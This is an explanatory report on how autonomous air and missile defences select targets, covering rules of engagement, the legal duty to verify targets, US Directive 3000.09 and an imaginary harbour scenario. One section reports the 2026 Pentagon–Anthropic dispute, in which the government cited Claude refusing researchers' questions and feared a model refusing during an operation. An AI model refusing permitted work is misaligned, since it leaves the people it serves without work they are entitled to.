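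Some statements only assign an identity or alert an operator. Others recommend an engagement that a person must approve, and the most permissive kind, "Auto-Special", launches missiles without further action. The captain decides which statements to activate. By activating an Auto-Special statement, the captain in effect decides in advance to fire on any track that fits it, although the crew can still block a launch with a fire-inhibit switch.

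A track qualifies if it meets every condition in at least one active firing statement. Adding a condition to a statement lets fewer tracks through that statement but doesn't restrict the others. For example, if a crew has a strict statement for fast missiles and adds a loose one for drones slower than 80 metres a second, light aircraft may now qualify, however strict the missile statement is. Someone therefore has to check all the active statements together.

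Patriot's software sorts each track by its flight path into categories such as aircraft, cruise missile or ballistic missile, and ranks threats by how soon they could reach what the battery protects. The crew can leave ballistic missiles in automatic mode while keeping aircraft in semi-automatic mode, where a person must approve each shot. This is sensible because a ballistic missile arrives fast and has no one aboard. But if the software mistakes an aircraft for a ballistic missile, the system can fire at it without a person's approval. The crew can put an individual track on hold if they notice it in time.

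**Phalanx** has far fewer settings. According to Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the gun searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and assesses the result without operator input during an engagement. Its own radar determines whether an object is approaching, how fast it is moving and whether it could hit the ship. The gun has traditionally not used the coded replies that identify friendly aircraft, so the crew has to protect a friendly helicopter by other means, such as switching the gun out of automatic mode or pressing hold-fire before the helicopter comes close.

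Iron Dome selects targets by predicting where each rocket will land. Its radar tracks the rocket for the first part of its flight, and its computer projects the rest of the path. Commanders define the areas to defend. They must also choose a safety margin, because no prediction is exact.

Suppose the error in the predicted landing point, measured towards the nearest row of houses, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 metres. A rocket predicted to land 400 metres short of the houses has about a 2 per cent chance of reaching them, and one predicted to land 200 metres short has about a 16 per cent chance. A 400-metre margin protects more people than a 200-metre one, but it uses more interceptors on rockets that would mostly have hit nothing. Tracking for longer would improve the prediction but leave the interceptor less time to reach the rocket. The software compares each prediction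 with the margin, but somebody has to choose the margin beforehand, which means deciding how much risk the people in those houses will bear.

### A harbour, three tracks

The harbour and all the criteria in this example are imaginary. A missile battery with a radar 40 metres above the sea guards a naval base and an oil terminal. The rules of engagement allow it to defend both sites against hostile acts and hostile intent, and no force has been declared hostile. The weapons control status is tight. The crew has set the battery to fire automatically at any track within 25 kilometres that meets five criteria. It must ask for approval before firing at any other track that gives no friendly reply and heads for the harbour.

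Three objects approach: an anti-ship missile, an airliner with a failed transponder descending towards a nearby airport, and a friendly fighter coming home low and fast. The fighter's identification codes expired during the flight, and its pilot, short of fuel, has left the corridor that the base reserves for returning aircraft.

| Criterion for automatic fire | Missile | Airliner | Fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
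| Faster than 250 m/s | Yes (300) | No (130) | Yes (260) |
| Lower than 100 m | Yes (8) | No (1,500) | Yes (90) |
| Course within 2 km of the harbour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No friendly reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside the return corridor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Battery fires unless stopped | Operator must decide | Battery fires unless stopped |

The missile is the case the crew chose these settings for. It comes over the horizon about 38 kilometres away and reaches the 25-kilometre line 42 seconds later. Building a track takes 10 seconds, which leaves the crew about half a minute to object, though it has no reason to. An incoming missile is a hostile act, so the rules of engagement permit the shot. The status also permits it if the commander has accepted that anything meeting the five criteria counts as identified hostile.

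The airliner fails the speed and height tests, so the software refers it to an operator when it is 30 kilometres away. The officer in charge has no positive evidence that it is an enemy and has seen no hostile act, so a shot is not allowed under weapons tight. At its present speed, the aircraft needs more than three minutes to come within 5 kilometres, which gives the officer time to ring the airport, call on the emergency frequency and point a camera at it. Under weapons free, the weapons control status would no longer protect an airliner that nobody had identified as friendly. The rules of engagement and the law would still protect it, but only through the officer's judgement.

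No one has to approve the shot at the fighter. The fighter meets every criterion, even though the rules and the status both exist to prevent such a shot. The radar picks it up some 65 kilometres away, well over two minutes before the battery launches. That gives the crew plenty of time to notice that the track is too high for a typical sea-skimming missile, or to ask the base which aircraft are due back. If nobody does, an interceptor flying at 700 metres a second will reach the fighter about 26 seconds after launch. A quick operator could still order hold fire and destroy the interceptor in flight.

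If the height limit were lowered from 100 to 50 metres, an operator would decide whether to fire on the fighter, and the battery would still fire on the missile automatically. But the battery would also need approval to fire on a missile flying at 60 metres. Loosening the criteria could be much worse. Suppose intelligence officers warn of slow cruise missiles, and the crew cuts the minimum speed to 110 metres a second and raises the height limit to 2,000 metres. The airliner now meets all five criteria and the battery will fire on it automatically, although nobody at headquarters has changed an order.

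### When must someone verify the target?

With those loosened settings, the battery could shoot down a passenger plane. The law of armed conflict plainly requires someone to check the target before the battery fires, but lawyers disagree about when. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I obliges those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its object is a military objective. This duty covers air defence because the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, including defensive ones. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but Sari notes that its law of war manual requires attackers to confirm that an object is the intended target.

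Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, divides verification into four tasks. The attacker has to gather information, judge its reliability, decide whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. He calls the last task individuation. A commander can decide in advance that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but that does not establish that the vehicle in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher and not a lorry.

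Sari therefore concludes that nobody can complete the verification when a commander activates a weapon that will choose its own target, because there is no particular object to examine yet. In his view, the duty to verify continues until the actual target has been confirmed. He supports this with the treaty's wording, which refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and with national practice on target lists. The Danish and Norwegian manuals, for instance, require forces to keep reassessing a target until they attack it, even if it is on an approved list.

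The ICRC places the decision earlier, when people activate the weapon. It holds that only people may judge whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes after activation, they must make that judgement at activation for every strike the weapon might carry out, wherever and for however long it operates. The limits that the ICRC proposes on targets, place and duration would make it possible to judge those strikes in advance.

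Sari replies that a machine may perform part of the legal task, and he finds nothing in Article 57 that reserves these tasks for human beings. He argues that if only people may verify targets, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, because people cannot finish verifying a target before it exists. Since the ICRC does not claim that all such weapons are unlawful, in his view it must accept that a machine may do part of the verification.

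A better answer for the ICRC is that a commander might verify a general statement beforehand, namely that anything meeting these criteria in this place over the next hour will be a missile. Over a base under mortar fire, where targets are so distinctive, such a statement is close to certain and a later check would add little. Over the harbour, the statement was reasonable with respect to civilian traffic under the original settings but false under the loosened ones. The disagreement therefore matters most in mixed airspace, where forecasts are least reliable and Sari's demand for confirmation of the actual object is more persuasive.

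He allows either people or machines to confirm a target. If people can verify it more reliably than the machine and it is feasible for them to do so, they must, other things being equal. If their involvement would destroy the military advantage, a machine may perform all four tasks, provided it can do them well enough and the benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. An officer with three minutes to check an airliner would have to use that time, while one with six seconds to stop a fast missile might leave the check to the software.

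The quality of that check depends on what the machine measures. Sari compares the Israeli Harpy, which searches for hostile radar signals and dives at their source, with a system modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that recognises targets from learned visual features. The Harpy detects the same signal that makes the object a target. Learned features are only a proxy for the legal category, so the result depends on how closely they match it. The harbour's criteria are also proxies. High speed just above the waves is good evidence of a missile, but the lack of a friendly reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

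Proportionality raises the same difficulty, since nobody can weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain before knowing what will be hit and where. Sari sees three ways to comply: return the decision to a person, automate the judgement, or program the weapon to break off when civilians may be at risk. He considers current AI unfit to make the judgement and expects weapons programmed to break off to be much less useful. Breaking off is also risky for a defensive battery, because if it holds fire when debris might land on the town, the missile may hit the oil terminal.

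McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, finds no treaty rule that sets a type or degree of human intervention. People with legal duties must still be practically able to meet them, so they need enough information about the attack and enough power to affect the weapon when circumstances change. The law already allows missiles that nobody can steer after launch and mines that nobody watches. McFarland therefore treats the requirement as risk management, in which the responsible person watches for and responds to developments that would make a violation unacceptably likely.

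This is a looser standard than Sari's, because it does not single out a task that must follow activation. In the harbour, the main question would be whether the crew could see the airliner's route and stop the shot in time. Sari and McFarland still agree that software may carry out steps in the targeting process, and Sari cites an earlier book by McFarland in support of this claim. But McFarland does not define an unacceptable risk, and Sari does not say how accurate a machine must be, so a commander who accepted either argument would still need to know how many mistaken shots are too many.

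### Do weapons control statuses already solve the problem?

In a column for Blaze Media (2026), Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative American think tank, argues that autonomous weapons should operate under the same three statuses that air defence crews have used for decades. The status would depend on how hard it is to tell targets from civilians. He would allow weapons free or tight against warships in the Taiwan Strait during a declared conflict, but only weapons hold in central Tehran. He points out that each status is a named decision for which someone is responsible, so the public would know whom to hold to account.

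Cherry and Johnson, then serving US military lawyers, conclude in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that current law and responsible state practice provide sufficient control over these weapons. They compare an autonomous system to a platoon of US Marines, since both have some freedom in how they carry out a mission, within limits set by a commander.

Thibeau is right that a familiar vocabulary helps, and the statuses let a commander vary the authority to fire by place and hour. But a status only sets how certain a crew must be of a target's identity, not what evidence the crew or the software needs to be that certain. The harbour battery was under weapons tight throughout, yet depending on its settings, it could have held fire on the airliner or destroyed it. A Marine who sees something unexpected can ask whether the order still makes sense, but software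 applies a speed threshold to whatever crosses it.

Thibeau also overstates what weapons hold requires. He gives the usual definition but claims that in Tehran this status "requires a human to authorize each engagement". The definition does not require this, because self-defence needs no separate order and a gun in automatic mode can carry it out. A government that wants a person to approve every shot must also order semi-automatic or manual mode.

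Responsibility is harder to assign than the column suggests. The commander who declares weapons free is responsible for that decision, but may never have seen the criteria the software uses to recognise a friend. The column also draws too sharp a contrast between environments, since cargo ships and fishing boats use the Taiwan Strait and some might still be there when the shooting started.

A commander can tighten the status of a battery by radio in minutes, but a new order will not reach a weapon that is searching a distant area without a radio link. The weapon will continue under the old status until it strikes, runs out of fuel or reaches a limit set before launch. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* partly covers this by requiring systems that cannot stay within the intended time and area to stop or consult an operator.

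Thibeau concedes that the directive does not connect its requirements to the weapons control statuses, and he wants new doctrine to do so. Deveraux finds, more broadly, that Pentagon policy explains how to gain approval to develop these weapons but gives commanders little guidance on using them. He proposes certified staff, clear authority to launch, a checklist of restrictions for each mission, and investigations when something goes wrong. He also warns against keeping the authority to launch at needlessly high levels. A checklist for the harbour would have to include the expiry time of the fighters' codes and the height of the approach to the airport, neither of which appears in a "weapons tight" order.

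## Who writes the rules, and by what steps?

A checklist like that is not binding until it becomes part of an order. In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules of engagement, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, issues them. The Joint Staff's operations directorate keeps the text up to date. Commanders adapt the rules to each mission by adding supplemental measures from a numbered list. An order about automatic mode would normally be one of these measures.

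### The numbered measures

A measure's number shows who can approve it. The Department of Defense blacked out most of the list of measures when it released the 2005 rules, but other passages and the sample messages reveal a few entries.

| Numbers | Who can approve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 001–099 | The Secretary of Defense | 009: protect and evacuate designated foreign nationals |
| 100–199 | Combatant commanders, unless the Secretary withholds the power | 110: use riot control agents |
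| 200–599 | Subordinate commanders, unless someone higher withholds the power | 257: stay 50 nautical miles from two countries' coasts |

Combatant commanders head the major US commands, most of which cover a region such as the Middle East or the Pacific.

The rules' description of measures 100–599 as limits that commanders can place on the use of force is slightly too simple. In one sample message, a task force troubled by crime around its base requests measure 110 to get permission to use pepper spray. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in the 2020 edition of a handbook for US military lawyers, instead puts the boundary between permissive and restrictive measures at 200. Measures that the Secretary or a combatant commander controls generally permit something that is otherwise restricted, while those left to subordinate commanders only restrict.

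The heading "Air Defense Measures" appears in the part of the list left to subordinate commanders. The text beneath it is secret, but the heading's position suggests that these measures are limits that a fairly junior headquarters can impose by itself.

### What "permissive" means

The drafters of the US standing rules called them permissive, because commanders may act unless a restriction applies. They didn't want commanders to hesitate over whether they could use force. A battery commander may therefore use automatic mode if no order mentions it and nothing in the secret text reserves it for higher command. The drawback is that a battery can start firing automatically without any higher headquarters having considered whether it should.

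Restricting automatic mode is difficult because supplemental measures cannot take away a unit's right of self-defence, for which the rules allow "all necessary means available". If a headquarters orders its ships to stay in semi-automatic mode and a captain has six seconds to stop a missile, the captain could argue that only automatic mode would work in time. The published text does not settle this, so a headquarters that wants a person to approve firing even in such cases should say so explicitly and expect a challenge.

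### From request to crew

Suppose the battery at the imaginary harbour belongs to an American task force, and the combatant commander has ordered every battery in the region to stay in semi-automatic mode. After two missile attacks at night, the battery commander wants an exception.

1. The battery's staff write a request that says what they want and why the existing order does not suit their situation.
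2. Task force headquarters can refuse it or pass it up. Its lawyers may also find that the battery already has the authority it is asking for.
3. The combatant commander approves the request and notifies the Secretary through the Chairman. If the restriction had come from the Secretary, the request would have had to go that far.
4. The approval goes out with a serial number, and the task force commander may add restrictions before passing it on.
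5. The battery changes its settings, and the crew practises under the new rule.

Each headquarters numbers its own messages, so the battery's Request Serial One might receive Approval Serial Five in reply. The numbers matter because a later message can cancel part of an earlier one, and a ship that missed the later message would still be following the old rule. The sample messages concern a border conflict between two invented countries. Under the first, US forces must stay 50 nautical miles offshore and warn American merchant ships away. The second lifts the distance limit, keeps the duty to warn, and adds surveillance of a third country's forces.

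### What the lawyers do

The operations staff lead the drafting with help from the lawyers, but the commander remains responsible for the result. A headquarters may set up a planning cell to draft the rules, and Enclosure J of the standing rules sets out the cell's work alongside the rest of the planning. The cell first collects the rules already in force, any relevant US, international and host-nation law, and the rules of any allies. When the staff test each possible plan in a war game, the cell notes which permissions the plan would need and at which decisions. It must also consider what would happen to the plan if a higher headquarters refused those permissions.

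*Rules of Engagement* lists four tasks for lawyers: finding out which rules currently apply, helping to request new ones, helping to pass the rules on, and helping to train people in them. The first task can be hard because the rules may change so often in the first days of an operation that lawyers have to check the message traffic for changes they have missed. The chapter also warns lawyers that senior staffs have already thought hard about the existing rules, so a request for new ones needs a reason that those staffs could not have foreseen. It adds that requests needing the Secretary's approval should be rare.

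The chapter's training advice is mostly about ground troops, who rehearse at a mock checkpoint while role players become steadily more threatening. For an air defence crew, the equivalent would be a simulated raid that includes an airliner and a returning friendly jet. Soldiers also carry a short card summarising the rules, and the chapter suggests printing it on paper of a new colour when the rules change.

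Its advice on wording is a problem for automated weapons. The advice is that lawyers should leave tactics and weapon safety steps out of the rules, and write something people can remember under stress. This suits a sentry, who needs a short rule and can use judgement. But a missile battery's speed and height limits look like tactics or technical detail, so a lawyer who followed the advice would leave them out, even though they determine what the battery shoots at.

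### NATO and coalitions

NATO separates political permission from the military order more clearly. A strategic commander sends a request to the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments decide by consensus. The Council replies with an authorisation, and the commander sends an implementation message to the forces. The commander may withhold some of the authority, so the governments could authorise automatic mode for a whole operation and the commander could grant it only to the batteries under attack.

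The current NATO procedure is in document MC 362/1. Boddens Hosang, a senior legal official at the Dutch defence ministry who wrote in a personal capacity, quotes its definition of rules of engagement in *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (2021). The definition covers both force and "actions which might be construed as provocative". NATO's list of sample rules has blanks that planners fill in for each operation with a particular place, force or weapon.

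Classified rules of engagement are awkward to teach from, so officers from four countries wrote an unclassified substitute, the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009). It sets out numbered series of rules that any country can choose from, with formats for messages that request, authorise and implement them. Series 10 to 13 cover self-defence, series 31 covers the identification of targets, and series 57 covers zones. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, from the US Naval War College, is a similar guide.

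The Sanremo menu has separate series of rules for land mines, naval mines and booby traps, all of which can go off when nobody is watching. These series are a precedent for giving a weapon its own rules when no one decides on each shot. The menu has no series headed "automatic mode" or "surface-to-air missiles", although its general rules on targets could cover both.

The handbook often offers contradictory versions of the same measure. This is deliberate, because countries disagree about the law, above all about self-defence. Some, including the United States, treat "hostile intent" as a reason to fire in self-defence. Others treat it as a matter for mission rules, which a government has to authorise.

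Suppose an American ship and an allied ship are sailing together when an unidentified aircraft dives towards them and ignores their calls. The American captain may judge that it shows hostile intent and fire. If the ally is from a country with different rules on hostile intent, its captain may first need a measure that nobody has requested, even though both captains see the same radar picture. Cole and colleagues advise coalitions to negotiate such differences rather than simply adopt the most restrictive version. If members cannot agree, they should at least tell one another which measures each country accepts, for instance in a matrix. Under the US standing rules, if a coalition's rules seem to conflict with the American right of self-defence, US forces follow their own rules until their superiors resolve the matter.

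Disagreement over the meaning of hostile intent is a bigger problem when countries share a fire-control network, because a single set of firing criteria can use only one definition. A coalition could avoid the problem by limiting automatic fire to missiles already in flight, which count as hostile acts, and leaving each country's officers to judge everything else.

### A measure for automatic mode

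If the combatant commander agreed to the harbour battery's request, the measure might read like this:

> The harbour battery may fire automatically only at anti-ship missiles heading for the naval base or the oil terminal, and only over the sea, within 25 kilometres of the battery and outside the airport's approach path. A track that meets the approved settings counts as such a missile. A person must approve all other shots. This authority begins at 22:00 tonight and ends at 04:00 tomorrow, unless the task force commander renews it. Only the battery commander or the deputy on duty may switch to automatic mode, but anyone at the console may switch it off. The crew must return to semi-automatic mode before a friendly aircraft comes within 45 kilometres, and at once if the link to the airport fails, if the battery fires at something the crew cannot explain, or if anyone changes the software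 or settings.

The measure needs an end time because settings that suit a raid can be dangerous afterwards, as the false-alarm calculation showed. With a fixed end time, the permission lapses unless someone decides to extend it, so it can't stay in force just because nobody remembered to cancel it.

The 45-kilometre limit is based on the crew's reaction time. The returning fighter in the earlier example flew at 260 metres a second. If the crew needs up to 60 seconds to hear about it from the air base and change the mode, the fighter will cover up to 15.6 kilometres. The crew must therefore have the warning before the fighter comes within about 41 kilometres, and the measure adds a small margin. If only headquarters could switch off automatic mode and that took five minutes, the fighter would cover 78 kilometres, so the warning would have to come when it was still 103 kilometres away, well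 beyond the range of the battery's radar. The measure therefore lets anyone turn automatic mode off, although it restricts who can turn it on.

### The gap between lawyers and engineers

How strict the measure is depends largely on the words "meets the approved settings". A lawyer can check that an anti-ship missile is a lawful target, but someone else has to translate that category into speeds, heights and courses, and a small technical choice can change what the rule allows.

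Suppose the settings require a missile to be below 50 metres, among other criteria, and the friendly fighter approaches at 90 metres. It meets the other criteria, so only the height limit keeps the system from classifying it as a missile. If the radar's height errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 metres, a single reading has a 0.4 per cent chance of putting the fighter below 50 metres. The chance rises to about 9 per cent if the standard deviation is 30 metres.

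The next choice is how many readings the software requires before it fires. If it takes ten independent readings and fires when any one of them is below 50 metres, the chance of firing on the fighter rises to about 62 per cent. If it requires three low readings in a row, the chance drops below 1 per cent, although real errors often persist from one reading to the next, which would make the chance higher than this. Both designs comply with the measure as written, and a lawyer who saw only the number 50 could not tell which one the software used.

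Formal responsibilities do little to close this gap. Enclosure J names operations officers, planners and lawyers, but no engineers. According to the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, Pentagon policy requires people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to follow the applicable rules of engagement. The engineer may have chosen the number of readings years before anyone wrote those rules. The weapon's legal reviewers may examine that choice, but they cannot know every harbour where it will matter.

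An engineer in the planning cell would help, but only if the others asked for more than an assurance that the settings comply with the rule. They could ask the engineer to run the proposed settings against a week of recorded traffic around the harbour and show the commander every track on which the battery would have fired. The commander could then approve the results as well as the wording, and have the test repeated after a software update.

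### Rules for the weapon, or a directive in advance?

Boddens Hosang argues that classic rules of engagement can still be used for autonomous weapons, but that rules aimed at operators may eventually need to give way to rules for specific weapons. Ordinary rules regulate what a weapon may be used for and leave its operation to the crew. In one of his examples, a directive may forbid artillery fire at targets nobody can see, but it doesn't specify how observers should contact the guns. This division works only while a person can interpret the rule at the moment of firing, which nobody does in automatic mode.

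Weapon-specific rules would show the people who approve the use of force how each weapon is set. A rule for Phalanx could cover friendly helicopters, while a rule for Patriot could cover aircraft that resemble missiles. But the rulebook would be longer and more technical, it would go out of date with each software version, and senior officials might sign pages they don't understand. Boddens Hosang also notes that rules of engagement generally leave the right of self-defence untouched, and that some automated defences may fall under that right. If so, a weapon-specific rule might not bind the guns that fire with the least human involvement.

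In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the Australian researcher Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they could no longer choose. After taking time to deliberate and seek advice, a commander would record in advance what an autonomous system may do when events move too fast for a person to follow or too slowly for anyone to stay attentive. The commander would take responsibility for those actions by agreeing to the directive.

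The idea suits air defence, where crews already rely on decisions made earlier, and a signed directive would at least show who made them. But the medical comparison is weak. Patients decide about their own bodies, whereas a commander's directive may kill people who never agreed to it. And when a patient's document doesn't fit the circumstances, a doctor can work out what the patient would have wanted, while software will apply the directive to an airliner that the commander never imagined. Sari's objection to verifying targets in advance also applies. A directive is therefore safest where almost nothing except missiles could meet its terms, and a person should decide about anything else.

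### Can a supplier set limits?

Suppliers can also limit how armed forces use their products. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went to court after a dispute about such limits. Claude is a general-purpose model, not fire-control software for a missile battery, but the dispute raised the question whether a company may rule out a use that the law and a commander's orders would allow.

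MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and that Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March, after talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. This allowed the Pentagon to keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it.

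The Pentagon's argument is about reliability in combat. Officials feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Anthropic replies that the law requires evidence of hostility or bad motive. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company says the ruling against it gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also says the Pentagon punished it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

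Courts have split over the two designations. In August a federal judge in California struck one down, finding that it exceeded the law and unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the law behind it does not require malicious intent. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, but the majority thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

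Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the same court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The California ruling still stands, but the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic's products under the designation that survived. A spokesperson told MeriTalk that the Pentagon has stopped using them.

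The two sides also describe the limits differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained on television on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That is much broader than the two uses Anthropic reportedly objected to. Even a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" would be hard to apply to air defence because the American and British definitions have differed so much.

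The Pentagon has good reason to fear that a model will refuse an instruction during an engagement, since a crew with nine seconds to respond has no time to resolve the problem. A buyer can read a contract term before signing, however, and choose another supplier. Engineers also know things about a model's errors that a commander does not, and a company may reasonably decline to sell a model for a task it cannot do safely. The appeals court counted both the refusals and the contract terms as evidence of risk, but a weapon's users should treat refusals as faults to find in testing and contract terms as limits to plan around.

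### What has Hegseth changed?

Hegseth has long complained that rules of engagement restrict soldiers too much. In September 2025 he told generals at Quantico, a Marine Corps base in Virginia, that US forces would not fight with "stupid rules of engagement". The speech was not an order, and no replacement for the 2005 standing rules has become public.

He has changed the rules in writing at least once, according to CBS News, which reported in February 2025 that he had signed a directive easing the limits on air strikes and commando raids outside conventional battlefields. As reported, the directive covered whom US forces may attack, not when a missile battery may fire. That month he also removed the senior uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, which changed who advises on the rules but not their text.

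A new edition of the standing rules would be a poor measure of his influence. Those rules are permissive, so most of the restrictions he dislikes would be in supplemental measures and regional orders, which he can cancel by messages that are normally secret.

His plans may also add a headquarters to the process. In a speech at Quantico on 30 September 2026, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. If it takes charge of forces in operations, the 2005 rules would let its commander approve measures 100–199 for them, unless the Secretary withheld that power. If it only develops and supplies autonomous weapons, ships and batteries would still get their rules from the regional commanders, but the new command could have considerable influence over the settings.

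## What reviews must the weapon and its rules pass?

Three reviews should take place before any headquarters chooses a battery's settings. Lawyers examine the weapon, senior officials decide whether to accept its autonomy, and a commander's staff check the rules of engagement for the mission. Different offices carry out these reviews, sometimes years apart, and look at different evidence, though people often call all three "the review". The table's autonomy column describes American policy.

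| | Legal review of the weapon | Approval of its autonomy | Review of the rules of engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can forces use this weapon lawfully? | Does the design leave people enough judgement, and does it work reliably? | Which permissions and limits does this mission need? |
| Who does it | Government or military lawyers | Three senior Pentagon officials, unless the weapon is exempt | The commander, with operations staff and lawyers |
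| Evidence | Design, intended use, test results | Test results, training, plans for use, the legal review | The mission, the threat, local traffic, the law, allies' rules |
| What triggers a repeat | A new weapon or a modification | A substantial change in algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures | A new mission, threat or ally, an incident, or the expiry of a measure |
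| Does a software update count? | Yes, if it amounts to a modification | Only if it takes the weapon outside the earlier approval | Not automatically |

A dangerous setting could get past all three reviews. When the crew at the imaginary harbour cut the minimum speed and raised the height limit, an airliner met every criterion for automatic fire. But the weapon was still the one the lawyers had reviewed. American policy would probably have exempted it from senior approval because it was defending a base. The rules of engagement contained no speeds or heights, so nobody had to amend them.

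### The legal review of the weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether forces can aim it at a military objective and limit its effects. Each state reviews its own weapons, and the article neither creates an international inspector nor requires states to publish the results.

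A weapon can pass this review even if someone could misuse it. A rifle passes, although a soldier could murder a prisoner with it, because the soldier chooses the target. In automatic mode, a battery's software applies the criteria for a target, so reviewers also need to know how often it misapplies them. The error rate depends on where the battery is, so tests on a desert range with no airliners overhead are weak evidence of how it would perform at a harbour next to an airport.

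The United States has not joined the Protocol, but Pentagon policy requires similar reviews. Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, reissued in January 2023, requires the military services to have lawyers review every intended purchase or modification of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. If the weapon needs senior approval, the lawyers complete a preliminary review before formal development and a second review before fielding, coordinating both with the Pentagon's general counsel.

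### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Above all, the directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not to mines or cyber weapons.

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each shot. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the earlier version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 version added neither rule. A captain could therefore exercise the required judgement when deciding to switch on automatic mode.

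The flexibility is useful when a missile leaves six seconds for a decision. But the directive does not define "appropriate", and the word could cover both an officer who approves every shot and a captain who activated a firing statement last week. A reviewer who thinks the captain's arrangement is too loose cannot point to a sentence that forbids it.

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research and engineering. At the earlier stage, the officials check the design and test plans, including whether the weapon's way of selecting targets accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target.

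At the later stage, reviewers require test results showing how the weapon performs under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to deceive it. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and someone must be watching for changes in its surroundings that could make it fail.

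None of these checks includes a maximum error rate. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this doesn't mean never engaging targets. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. That division is sensible, since a drone gun and a long-range missile need different thresholds. But a reader of the directive cannot tell how many mistaken shots the Pentagon would accept.

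It is also hard to tell how the senior review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it. The review may have deterred weak proposals, or the services may have designed their weapons to fit an exemption. When campaigners asked about reviews at a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official said he could not comment on individual systems.

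### The exemption for defences

Those three officials probably never review most air and missile defences. The directive exempts operator-supervised autonomous weapons that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. The exemption covers weapons defending a base with people in it, a crewed ship or vehicle, or a deployed drone or uncrewed vessel. DefenseScoop (2023) described the exempt systems as "more defensive in nature". A Phalanx on a destroyer and a Patriot battery at an air base both seem to qualify.

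The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. Military equipment includes aircraft, and the directive does not require them to be uncrewed. The exemption therefore appears to cover automatic fire at a fighter with a pilot aboard as well as at a missile.

The term "operator-supervised" is also less strict than it sounds. It describes a system designed so that operators can intervene before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". The directive sets no minimum time for intervening, so the harbour crew's two minutes to notice the friendly fighter could count as supervision, and so could two seconds for the operator of a gun. The directive's glossary does not define "local defense", so officials have to decide how far from a base a battery can shoot and still be defending it locally.

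The Department of Defense's 2012 version of the exemption was narrower in some respects. It covered only crewed platforms and bases with people in them, and it expressly excluded selecting humans as targets. The 2023 version added networked defences, which may stand some distance from the base they protect, and the defence of uncrewed vehicles. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog, as long as it defended itself only against equipment.

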